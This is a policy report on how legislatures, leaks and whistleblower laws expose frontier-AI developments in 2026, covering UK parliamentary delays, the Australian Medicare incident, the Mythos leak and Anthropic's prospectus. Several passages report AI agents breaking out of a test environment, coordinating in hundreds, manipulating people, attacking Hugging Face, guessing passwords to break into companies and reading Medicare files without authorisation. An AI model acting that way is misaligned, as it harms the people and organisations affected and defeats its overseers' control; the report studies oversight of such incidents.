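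The first draft of Florida's Senate Bill 484, for the 2026 session, prohibited public bodies from signing agreements that would stop them from telling the public about a possible data centre. Legislators in Wisconsin proposed a similar ban after several towns there had negotiated with data-centre developers in secret. A statewide ban would weaken a developer's threat to go to the next county, because officials there could not sign such agreements either, but the developer could still choose another state.

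Banning non-disclosure agreements may not make the information public. State public-records laws commonly exempt trade secrets, and some also protect negotiations with companies that are considering a move. Florida's law lets a company keep its plans to locate in the state confidential for twelve months if it asks in writing. Unless the legislature also changes that exemption, a developer that can no longer ask a county for a non-disclosure agreement can still keep its plans confidential by making a written request.

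## When are legislatures told, and does the timing matter?

Unlike residents at a planning hearing, legislators can question ministers, order officials to hand over documents and change the law. But they can ask about a model or an agreement only if they know it exists and are in session. In 2026 British MPs lost much more time to their own recesses than to waiting for ministers to answer, though some of the answers contained little detail.

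### How Parliament gets answers

A British minister with news for the House of Commons can make an oral statement, followed by questions from MPs, or a written one, without questions. If no minister comes forward, an MP can apply to the Speaker, who chairs the debates, for an urgent question. If the Speaker grants it, a minister must answer in the chamber, usually the same day.

Written questions are easier to ask, but ministers can also avoid answering them more easily. On 2 January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether AISI, Britain's testing body, had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied twelve days later that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers have been more willing to discuss such access when the news was good. In June, one told the House of Lords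 that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A select committee, a small cross-party group of MPs that examines one area of policy, can summon witnesses and demand documents. To get them to comply, it relies mostly on the embarrassment a refusal would cause. The Commons can find a witness in contempt, but it has not fined anyone since 1666.

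The whole House has a stronger power to order the government to produce documents. In November 2018 MPs used this procedure, called a humble address, to demand the full legal advice on Brexit. Ministers produced only a summary. On 4 December the House found them in contempt by 311 votes to 293, and the government published the advice the next day. That government had no majority of its own, whereas one with a large majority, as Labour has had since 2024, can normally vote such an order down.

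These orders are harder to enforce when the documents involve national security. In June 2021 the Canadian House of Commons ordered the government to hand over unredacted documents about two scientists who had lost their jobs at a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. The government refused and went to court, and the order lapsed with that year's election. Later a few MPs read the documents in confidence, while retired judges ruled on the redactions. The documents were released in February 2024, and the MPs said that most of the withheld material seemed to be about embarrassment for the agency that ran the laboratory, not national security. This process protected real secrets without leaving the decision to ministers, but the release came more than two and a half years after the original order.

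### The rule that Parliament hears first

Under the British prime minister's Ministerial Code, ministers should make "the most important announcements of government policy" in Parliament first when it is in session, but they often don't. In May 2025 an MP listed recent examples in the Commons, including an immigration policy that the prime minister had announced in a speech a few hours before Parliament sat. The MP complained that ministers could ignore the rule with "no sanction" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That November the Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, reminded ministers of the rule "once again" (Parallel Parliament).

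The Speaker can rebuke a minister or grant an urgent question, but he does not enforce the Ministerial Code. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards can open an inquiry at his own discretion, according to his *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). Only the prime minister can impose a penalty, which can range from a public apology to dismissal. A penalty is unlikely when the prime minister made or approved the announcement.

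In January 2026 a Commons committee concluded that the rule was sound but that ministers regularly broke it, according to Beyond the Vote's *Ministerial Statements and the Ministerial Code* (2026). Wired-Gov's *Government must comply with Ministerial Code or rewrite it* reports that the committee called the situation untenable and told the government to obey the Code or rewrite it. Lucy Powell, who then managed the government's business in the Commons, had told the committee that ministers brought important announcements to the House "where possible", according to a UK Parliament transcript. In June the government agreed to broaden some of the wording but declined to make the rule mandatory. It maintained that the prime minister, not Parliament, decides what the Code contains, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

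Even if ministers always followed the rule on announcing government policy to Parliament, MPs would learn little about new models. A company's decision to release a model is not government policy, and because testing in Britain is voluntary, ministers may have no decision of their own to announce.

### Britain from July to December 2026

Two Commons committees questioned ministers on 8 July. Narayan, the AI minister, gave evidence in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face three days later. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably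 responsible. MPs had left for the summer by that date.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the same fortnight, and his plans included breaking up Kendall's department. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes an urgent question about this in the Lords. The Lords sat for a week longer than the Commons, so MPs had to wait until September to ask about it.

The UK Parliament's *Recess dates and non-sitting periods* lists Commons recesses from 17 July to 31 August and from 16 September to 11 October. In those twelve weeks, the Commons was in session only from 1 to 15 September. The table shows how long MPs waited for news of seven events.

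| Event | Until the Commons next sat | Until MPs got an account or a hearing | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 July:** OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack | 43 days | 49 days | Written statement |
| **4 August:** AISI reveals an incident in its own tests | 28 days | 34 days | The same written statement |
| **1 September:** Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access | None | 8 days | A question to the prime minister |
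| **22 September:** New models come out that the US reportedly wanted withheld from AISI | 20 days | 21 days | Committee hearing |
| **28 September:** The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 14 days | 15 days | The same hearing |
| **28–29 November:** AISI's warning letter reaches the prime minister | 1–2 days | 1–2 days | The prime minister's evidence |
| **30 November:** Anthropic announces its training delay | None | 3 days | Written answer |

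Once the Commons was sitting, MPs never waited more than eight days to be told. Recess explains nearly all of the longer delays. Ministers can ask the Speaker to recall the House during a recess, but backbenchers cannot. Ministers did this in April 2025, when the House met on a Saturday and passed a law on British Steel that day. Committees can still send letters and meet during a recess.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, sent Narayan questions about the Hugging Face attack. According to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what developers had to report, whether those requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wanted a reply by 18 September, when the House would be in recess again.

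*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) is a written statement made to the House three days after her letter. Narayan described agents that had broken out of a test environment, coordinated in their hundreds over several days and tried to get people to take actions their operators had not intended. He announced £115 million for work on biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents. But he did not tell MPs what developers had to report, or whether he thought voluntary commitments were enough.

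Narayan also wrote that existing best practice "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". One of the incidents happened at AISI, where models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). An MP might reasonably have asked why the government's own institute had not followed best practice, and could have done so within minutes of an oral statement.

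Another committee had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then offered a date during the recess. Byrne had said the meeting was central to an inquiry that was nearly finished.

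On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports Burnham's reply that AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them. Byrne got a more useful answer in a letter from de Zoete, who wrote that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

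The problem grew while MPs were away. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never publicly confirmed that AISI had lost access on this wider scale. On 12 October, the day the Commons returned, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did so in a speech at Imperial College London, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

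Narayan announced the end of a problem that ministers had never confirmed to MPs. Quiet diplomacy may have been the best way to get the access back, and a Commons row in late September might have made the White House less willing to yield. But the talks had succeeded by 12 October, and Narayan still announced the news at a university before telling MPs, or at least on a day when he could have told them in person. Whether he broke the Code depends on whether this was one of the government's "most important" announcements, a term the Code does not define.

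The hearing on 13 October provided much better scrutiny. Byrne's committee had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta three weeks earlier to ask for written answers in advance, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. On the day, MPs could check each panel's evidence against the next. They heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and immediately put that evidence to the companies. They then questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

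Anthropic and OpenAI told the committee that at least some rules should be mandatory, while Google DeepMind and Meta declined to agree. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary "for the moment". Onwurah had raised much the same subject with Narayan 39 days earlier, and Parliament had been in recess for 26 of those days. Byrne said officials admitted that the government had still not decided how or when it would act. His committee opened an inquiry with no end date so it can return to unanswered questions.

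Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees. He read out parts of a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend, including its belief that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. He told MPs all this promptly and in public, as the Code intends.

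The government published the letter the same day, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. AISI had also written that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more powerful systems, and that signs of AI improving itself might appear only after the process had begun. The government could easily have sent the committee a copy on Sunday evening. MPs who had read those passages that night could have asked Burnham what he planned to do if the signs came too late.

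Burnham spoke to Amodei on Saturday. On Monday Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run, and the Conservative MP David Reed asked the Foreign Office whether it had discussed the decision with the United States. The minister replied three days later that Britain "engages regularly" with the United States on AI (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). He did not say whether they had discussed Anthropic. Reed had asked about a pause in the "release" of Anthropic's next model rather than the training run, a confusion that also appeared in some of the press, and this imprecision made his question easier to answer with generalities.

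### The Medicare case in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the incident public about two weeks later, and parliamentarians held a hearing on 6 October.

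The hearing took place 110 days after the access, but the government had known about it for only 26 days. OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice what its agent had done, then another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. A strict rule on telling Parliament could have removed only the last 26 days of the delay.

Albanese had a fair reason to wait a few days, because officials needed to find out what the agent had read and fix the security hole before criminals heard about it. Patients had an interest in both a quick announcement and a secure website. OpenAI's delay in giving notice after the discovery is harder to defend, since it could have told the government without alerting anyone else.

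If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied in Australia, the government would have known by 3 September at the latest. But an agent reading files it should not have seen might not qualify as a critical safety incident under the American laws, no matter how sensitive the website was.

### Hearings and closed briefings in Congress

Committees of the US Congress can hold public hearings and issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). The majority party controls both, so the minority mostly writes letters. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes one letter in which the senior Democrats on two House committees, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on President Trump's use of AI chatbots, including contracts, cybersecurity and past incidents. Without a subpoena, they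 could not make the White House reply.

A subpoena can also take years to produce testimony. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019. He fought it with the administration's support and did not testify until June 2021, after a new president had taken office. A developer could release several generations of models in that time.

Almost nothing is public about closed briefings to Congress on frontier models in 2026. Trump's June order does not require such briefings, and its detailed framework remains secret. Members may have heard about particular models in classified sessions that they might not be free to discuss. The request from Raskin and Garcia concerned officials' use of chatbots, not the release of new models.

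Congress's formal procedure for very sensitive secrets covers covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. The president normally reports these to the intelligence committees of both chambers. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Since 2010 he has had to give the other committee members a general description and, after 180 days, either let them see the full report or explain in writing why not. Giving a company early access to a model is not a covert action, so officials can choose how many members to brief about it, if any.

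### What a compressed briefing takes away

Suppose officials invite a few senior legislators to a secure room at five in the afternoon. They explain that a developer has a model that can break into most hospital networks and that forty companies will get access to it at nine the next morning. The legislators have an hour, and they cannot keep the slides, bring an engineer or tell their colleagues.

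Without an engineer, the legislators cannot tell whether the hospital claim is overstated or understated. If they cannot keep documents, they cannot compare this briefing with the next one or prove later that somebody misled them. They also cannot gather support for an objection, because they may not repeat what they heard. Officials can later say truthfully that they consulted Congress, but the forty companies already have contracts, so an objection would have to be strong enough to reverse a decision.

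Something similar happened with the surveillance programme that President George W. Bush authorised in October 2001. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress briefed on it, wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". He could not consult his staff or a lawyer, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He could do little more than keep a sealed copy of the letter. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times in December 2005.

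The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the CIA's detention programme, published in part in 2014, is stronger evidence because the committee's staff could read the CIA's own records. They found that the CIA first briefed the committee's leaders on its interrogation techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. Most other committee members heard about the techniques four years later, on the day President Bush disclosed the programme publicly. The committee also concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but denied that it had systematically misled anyone.

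Earlier notice would not have solved every problem. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that Congress oversees intelligence poorly largely because its members choose to. Voters rarely reward the work, so few members devote years to learning it. If she is right, an extra month's notice about a model would not help a committee with nobody who can understand a test report. AI may be somewhat different, since data centres and jobs give members a reason to take an interest.

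Research on rushed laws mostly supports the worry about time. James Curry interviewed members of the House of Representatives and their staff for *Legislating in the Dark* (2015). He found that party leaders gain power by releasing long bills shortly before a vote, because members who don't have time to read them must rely on what their leaders tell them.

Britain's Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 shows what can go wrong when a government tells its legislature late. In April 2014 the EU's top court struck down the rules that made phone companies keep customers' records. The government waited three months, until 10 July, to announce an emergency bill. The Commons passed it in one day, and it became law a week after the announcement. Two MPs challenged the Act, and in 2015 the High Court ruled that part of it was unlawful.

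But laws passed quickly are not always bad. In February 2008 Parliament took three days to pass the law that let the government nationalise Northern Rock, a failing bank whose depositors could have withdrawn their money during a long debate. The main powers in that law lasted only a year, and Parliament replaced them with a more carefully considered Act in 2009. The House of Lords Constitution Committee, in its 2009 report on fast-track legislation, recommended that rushed laws normally expire in this way. The 2014 Act also had an expiry date, so Parliament had to reconsider the subject by the end of 2016.

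These examples are not a fair sample, because governments rush laws when the problem is already difficult, and some of the mistakes might have happened without the rush. An expiry date is also less useful for a model release than for a statute, because Parliament can let a power lapse but cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

Governments have good reasons to compress some briefings. A larger audience makes a leak more likely, and even cabinet-level discussions leak, as one about Huawei did from Britain's National Security Council in 2019. Officials can reasonably withhold details of an unrepaired software flaw even from legislators, but that does not justify preventing a legislator from consulting an expert with security clearance, who could attend the same briefing.

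### Chevaline

Britain concealed the cost of its Chevaline weapons programme from Parliament for most of the 1970s. Its nuclear submarines carried American Polaris missiles, and the Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow that might have stopped them. Chevaline was a project to give the missiles decoys and hardened warheads so that they could get through. Edward Heath's Conservative government started the main programme, and Labour continued it after 1974. Only a small group of ministers knew the details.

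Chevaline was estimated to cost £175 million at 1972 prices. On 24 January 1980 Francis Pym, the Conservative defence secretary, revealed the project to the Commons and put its cost at £1 billion. Prices had roughly tripled in between, so part of the increase was inflation. Even if the Ministry of Defence had spent all the money in 1980, the project would have cost almost twice the estimate in real terms. The ministry had spent much of it earlier, when each pound was worth more, so the real overrun was larger than that.

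MPs approved the defence budget every year but could not see how much of it was for Chevaline, so nobody outside government could ask why the cost kept rising. In a 1982 report, the Public Accounts Committee, which checks government spending for the Commons, criticised the ministry's management of the project and the failure to tell Parliament about it. The ministry afterwards began giving the committee a regular statement on its largest projects.

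The government argued that disclosure would have revealed to the Soviet Union that Britain doubted its own missiles, and perhaps helped Soviet engineers to defeat the new ones. This is a good argument for keeping the design of the decoys secret but a weaker one for hiding the cost, since Pym announced the project's name, purpose and price about two years before it entered service, and ministers apparently thought deterrence would survive. Labour also had a political motive for secrecy, because it had told voters in 1974 that it had renounced any move towards a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Ministers could argue that Chevaline only improved the old generation, but they would have struggled to persuade their own MPs.

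### AUKUS

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership under which Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Scott Morrison's government had negotiated it in secret for months while Australia still had a contract to buy submarines from France. It briefed Anthony Albanese, then the Labor opposition leader, and three of his colleagues the day before the announcement. Within a day they agreed to support the largest defence project in Australian history. An election was due within nine months, and opposing the plan would have opened Labor to accusations that it was weak on defence.

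The costs became clear much later. The cancelled French project cost taxpayers about A$3.4 billion in total, most of it spent before the cancellation. In March 2023 the government estimated that AUKUS would cost between A$268 billion and A$368 billion over three decades. Albanese, who was prime minister by then, announced the plan.

Australia is supposed to buy at least three submarines from the United States in the 2030s, but the US Navy doesn't have enough for itself, a problem independent experts could have raised in 2021. The Congressional Research Service has reported that American shipyards were completing about 1.2 submarines a year and would need to complete about 2.3 to supply both countries. Parliament's treaties committee later examined the agreement for sharing nuclear secrets, but by then Australia had cancelled its contract for French submarines and had no other new ones on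 order.

Morrison had stronger grounds for secrecy than the British governments of the 1970s. The United States had shared this technology only with Britain and might have refused Australia. If France had learned of the talks first, Australia could have lost the French submarines without getting any American ones. China would also have had months to put pressure on the Australian, British and American governments.

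These reasons don't explain why the opposition's leaders were told only the day before. In May 2022 the journalist Peter Hartcher reported in the Sydney Morning Herald that American officials had wanted assurance of support from both parties months earlier. Morrison maintained that telling more people would have put the negotiations at risk. He could have briefed the same four people in July, under the same secrecy terms, and let them question a naval engineer. They might have reached the same decision, but they would have had time to ask who would build the submarines.

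## What do leaks reveal, and what do they distort?

Some facts become public without a decision by anyone authorized to release them. A company can expose a document by mistake, or an insider can pass one to a journalist without permission. An employee protected by a whistleblower law can report a danger to officials, and an outsider can sue a government for its records. Leaked documents can reach the public within hours, while a lawsuit may take more than a year. But usually nobody can check what a leaker has left out, whereas a judge can review what a government has removed from its records.

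### The Mythos draft

On 26 March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that the draft announcement of an unreleased model was in a publicly searchable data store. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Roy Paz, of the security company LayerX, and Alexandre Pauwels, of the University of Cambridge, had separately found the material. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless the user changed a setting.

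Anthropic closed the store to the public that day, blamed "human error" and described the files as early drafts. It also confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few customers. The confirmation mattered as much as the documents, because without it readers could not have been sure that the model existed.

In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Claude Mythos, that the model was far ahead of any other in hacking ability, and that organisations defending their software would get it first. The draft had two versions, one for each name the company was apparently considering. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) notes that the subtitle of the "Capybara" version still called the model Mythos.

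Anthropic published its official account, *Project Glasswing* (2026), twelve days later. It repeated the main claims but added evidence and details that readers did not have when they saw the warning in March. The evidence included a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The account also named eleven partner organisations, said that more than forty others had access, and disclosed that Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials.

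The release plans also changed, at least in wording. In the draft, Anthropic said it was working to make the model more efficient "before any general release", but in April it said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Both drafts said the name evoked the "connective tissue" between ideas, while the official account traced it to the Greek word for a narrative.

Investors acted on the leak's incomplete account. CrowdStrike's shares fell 5.4 per cent and Palo Alto Networks' 5.5 per cent during the day's trading, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*. In April, Anthropic listed both companies as partners and said that many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks, so the two may already have had the model when investors sold their shares for fear of it.

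The exposure also affected people who had nothing to do with the model. One file's title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and another file described a private retreat for European chief executives at an English country hotel. Fortune published little about either, but anyone else who found the store could have read the files.

### Anthropic's confidential prospectus

Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus and reported on it on 29 September and 20 October, before the company published the document on 26 October. The third-quarter revenue in the table comes from a private meeting with investors, and the other early figures come from the draft.

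| | Reported early | Published by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Net loss, first half of 2026** | $80.7bn | $80.748bn |
| **Accounting charge within that loss** | $72bn | $72.388bn |
| **Compute and infrastructure, first half** | Nearly $9bn | $8.945bn |
| **Founders' share of votes** | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| **Third-quarter revenue** | $16.8bn | $17.0bn |
| **Minimum payments to Microsoft** | $31.4bn | $44.9bn |
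| **Maximum payments to SpaceX** | $84.5bn | $120.5bn |

Reuters' story about the filing, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, says the filing confirmed Reuters' exclusives. Reuters was judging its own work, but the figures support the claim. The Microsoft and SpaceX amounts differ because those contracts grew after the September draft.

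Accurate figures could still mislead. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), which carried the October report from Reuters, led with the first-half loss of $80.7 billion in its headline. Nine-tenths of that loss was an accounting charge that arose mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable, which raised the value of notes its lenders could swap for shares. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million. The article explained the charge, but a reader who saw only the headline would have thought the business was in much worse shape than it was.

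The September report on the founders' votes had a similar problem. A heading in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* said that the leadership would "control" the company through a special share, but the text below it said that this share would help elect only some of the directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms the 50.1 per cent, which lets the founders outvote the other shareholders, but also explains that a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board.

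Leaks from different drafts, or different readings of one draft, can also seem to contradict each other. In October, Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* repeated a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic might spend $750 billion on additional computing, while Reuters was still using its September figure of $518 billion. Ordinary readers could not tell which figure was right because they did not have the underlying documents.

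Publication makes mistakes easier to correct, though it does not prevent them. Forlini described the $417 billion of commitments as a single deal, and anyone who doubted this could check the prospectus.

These leaks informed the public at most 27 days sooner, and nobody could buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange until 19 November. People who owned shares in its suppliers benefited more, since they could trade at once. The leak about the investor meeting was easier to justify, because Reuters showed everyone else roughly what large investors had already seen. American law lets a company sound out such investors privately before a listing, and Anthropic gave them its third-quarter revenue on 14 October, 19 days before it published the figure.

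### Google's answer to the Wall Street Journal

The prospectus would have come out anyway, but Google might never have made its September disclosure about Gemini's break-ins at three companies if the Wall Street Journal had not asked. By Google's account, as KTVU reports it, Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details it had found in a public repository. Gemini apparently did not need to discover an unknown flaw, which makes the break-ins less impressive as hacking but not much less worrying, because other companies also leave their passwords exposed.

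OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-ins by early August. Anthropic had found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, so Google may have been partway through a similar search when the newspaper called. Google may also have warned the three companies privately. Even so, the public should not have to depend on a reporter thinking to ask, since one who asked about the wrong month or model might have received a truthful denial.

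### The Pentagon's AI contracts

In July 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Official announcements gave few details. The department and Anthropic later had a public dispute over the military use of AI, but the contract at issue remained secret.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts contained a clause on sharing information between the company and the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, said this seemed to be the first explicit account of how closely the developers were working with the Pentagon.

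The government had heavily redacted many of the pages. It had released only one of the four companies' contracts for work on classified networks, OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other three. Readers therefore could not compare the terms the companies had accepted for the most sensitive work.

The lawsuit produced the contract texts, which are better evidence than an anonymous official's description. An agency can withhold classified material and confidential business information under the Act, but if the requester objects, it must justify its redactions to a judge. California's SB 53 has no comparable check on what developers redact. But The Intercept published in September 2026, about fourteen months after the companies signed and well after the dispute with Anthropic. The Act also applies only to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to obtain a contract between two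 companies.

### What whistleblower laws protect

A leak and a protected complaint both revealed how OpenAI treated departing staff. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the promise.

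That July, journalists obtained a letter in which whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get permission before giving information to regulators and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to report. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action since. It may have dealt with the complaint privately, but the leak to Vox got a visible result much faster.

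California's SB 53 has since given some AI employees whistleblower protection. A frontier developer may not punish or contractually silence employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

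If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would not usually cover a contractor or an engineer outside the safety team. California's general labour law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. But a data-centre engineer who reports that a dangerous model's weights are poorly guarded may have no protection under either law if the developer has broken no rule. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press.

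The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader in both respects. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. A whistleblower can go public and keep their protection if they reported to an authority first and it did not act in time, normally within three months. They can also do so immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

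The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so it may not cover someone who reports a danger that the AI Act permits. It also does not override national rules on classified information. It would be of doubtful use to an engineer employed in San Francisco, where most of the leading American developers do much of their work.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the developer had broken no law. They could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

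Employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, already have federal protection when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. That protection could cover reports of a false safety claim important enough to mislead investors, but not reports of a danger the company had honestly described.

### The Huawei leak of 2019

On 23 April 2019, Britain's National Security Council, where senior ministers meet intelligence and military chiefs, discussed the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei. Within hours, the Daily Telegraph reported that Prime Minister Theresa May had agreed to let Huawei supply less sensitive parts of the country's 5G network, despite objections from several ministers, whom the newspaper named.

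MPs used the report to obtain an urgent question two days later. The leak brought Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for telecoms, to the Commons, but it did not make him explain the policy. He told MPs that the government had not made a final decision and would announce one to Parliament.

The argument soon turned to who had leaked the information. May dismissed her defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, on 1 May, saying there was compelling evidence that he was responsible. He denied it. The next day, MPs used another urgent question to discuss the leak and whether the police should investigate. The police then said the disclosure was not a crime under the Official Secrets Act, so the published details probably did much less damage than the breach of confidence.

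The government announced its final decision on 28 January 2020, 280 days after the meeting. It excluded Huawei from the core of the network and limited the company to 35 per cent of the rest, close to what the Telegraph had described. In March, 38 Conservative MPs rebelled over the policy and lost. The government reversed the policy in July, citing new American sanctions on Huawei, not pressure from Parliament.

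The leak modestly improved MPs' scrutiny of the decision. They already knew that ministers were reviewing the subject, but the Telegraph told them which ministers were worried, and they had nine months to prepare. They learned more about the actual risk from an official report published in March 2019, before the leak, in which a board overseeing British tests of Huawei's equipment described serious defects in the company's software engineering.

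Wright said the leak was unacceptable whatever the motive, because officials would stop giving candid advice if they could not trust ministers to keep it private. This is hard to test because there is no record of advice that officials decided not to write down. The closest evidence comes from Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which took full effect in 2005. Researchers at University College London interviewed officials for *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) and found little sign that the Act had made them write less down.

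Leaks might have a stronger effect, because the Act lets officials withhold much policy advice that a leaker could release. Ministers who fear a leak can also invite fewer people to meetings, which protects the secret but excludes some of the people most likely to notice a mistake.

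## Does compulsory disclosure change behaviour?

Compulsory disclosure has changed how restaurants, water companies and surgeons behave, and some of the changes surgeons made harmed patients. No study has measured whether California's SB 53, or any other AI disclosure law, has changed how developers test, secure or release their models.

### From publication to better conduct

A disclosure rule relies on other people to make a company improve. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, call this process an "action cycle". A company publishes facts about a risk. People who can act on the facts see them, understand them and change what they buy or whom they support. The company then has to notice the change, work out the reason for it and reduce the risk. If any step fails, the rule adds paperwork costs for the company without making anyone safer.

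In 2004 Fung and colleagues distinguished policies that merely have effects from those that are effective, meaning that the changes they cause serve their purpose. After American factories had to report their toxic emissions, they reduced the total, but some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic, and others changed only how they estimated their emissions. The researchers found that an effective policy usually has to give people information when and where they make a decision, in a form that lets them compare the options. Few rules meet this standard, and in their book on eighteen disclosure policies, Fung and colleagues describe disclosure policies as "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

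Weil and colleagues advise governments to use a tool other than disclosure when there is no agreed way to measure a risk, nobody can explain the risk clearly, or no agency can oversee the disclosure system. AI has all three problems to some degree.

A system card can run to hundreds of pages, and hardly anyone reads one before choosing a chatbot. Disclosure therefore depends on specialists, such as journalists, researchers and large customers, to read the documents for everyone else. The Midas Project did this for GPT-5.3-Codex and made a complaint, which has led to no public finding.

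### Restaurant grades and water reports

Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. In a 2003 study, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue, inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 per cent. For years this was the standard example of disclosure that works, and Fung and colleagues used it too.

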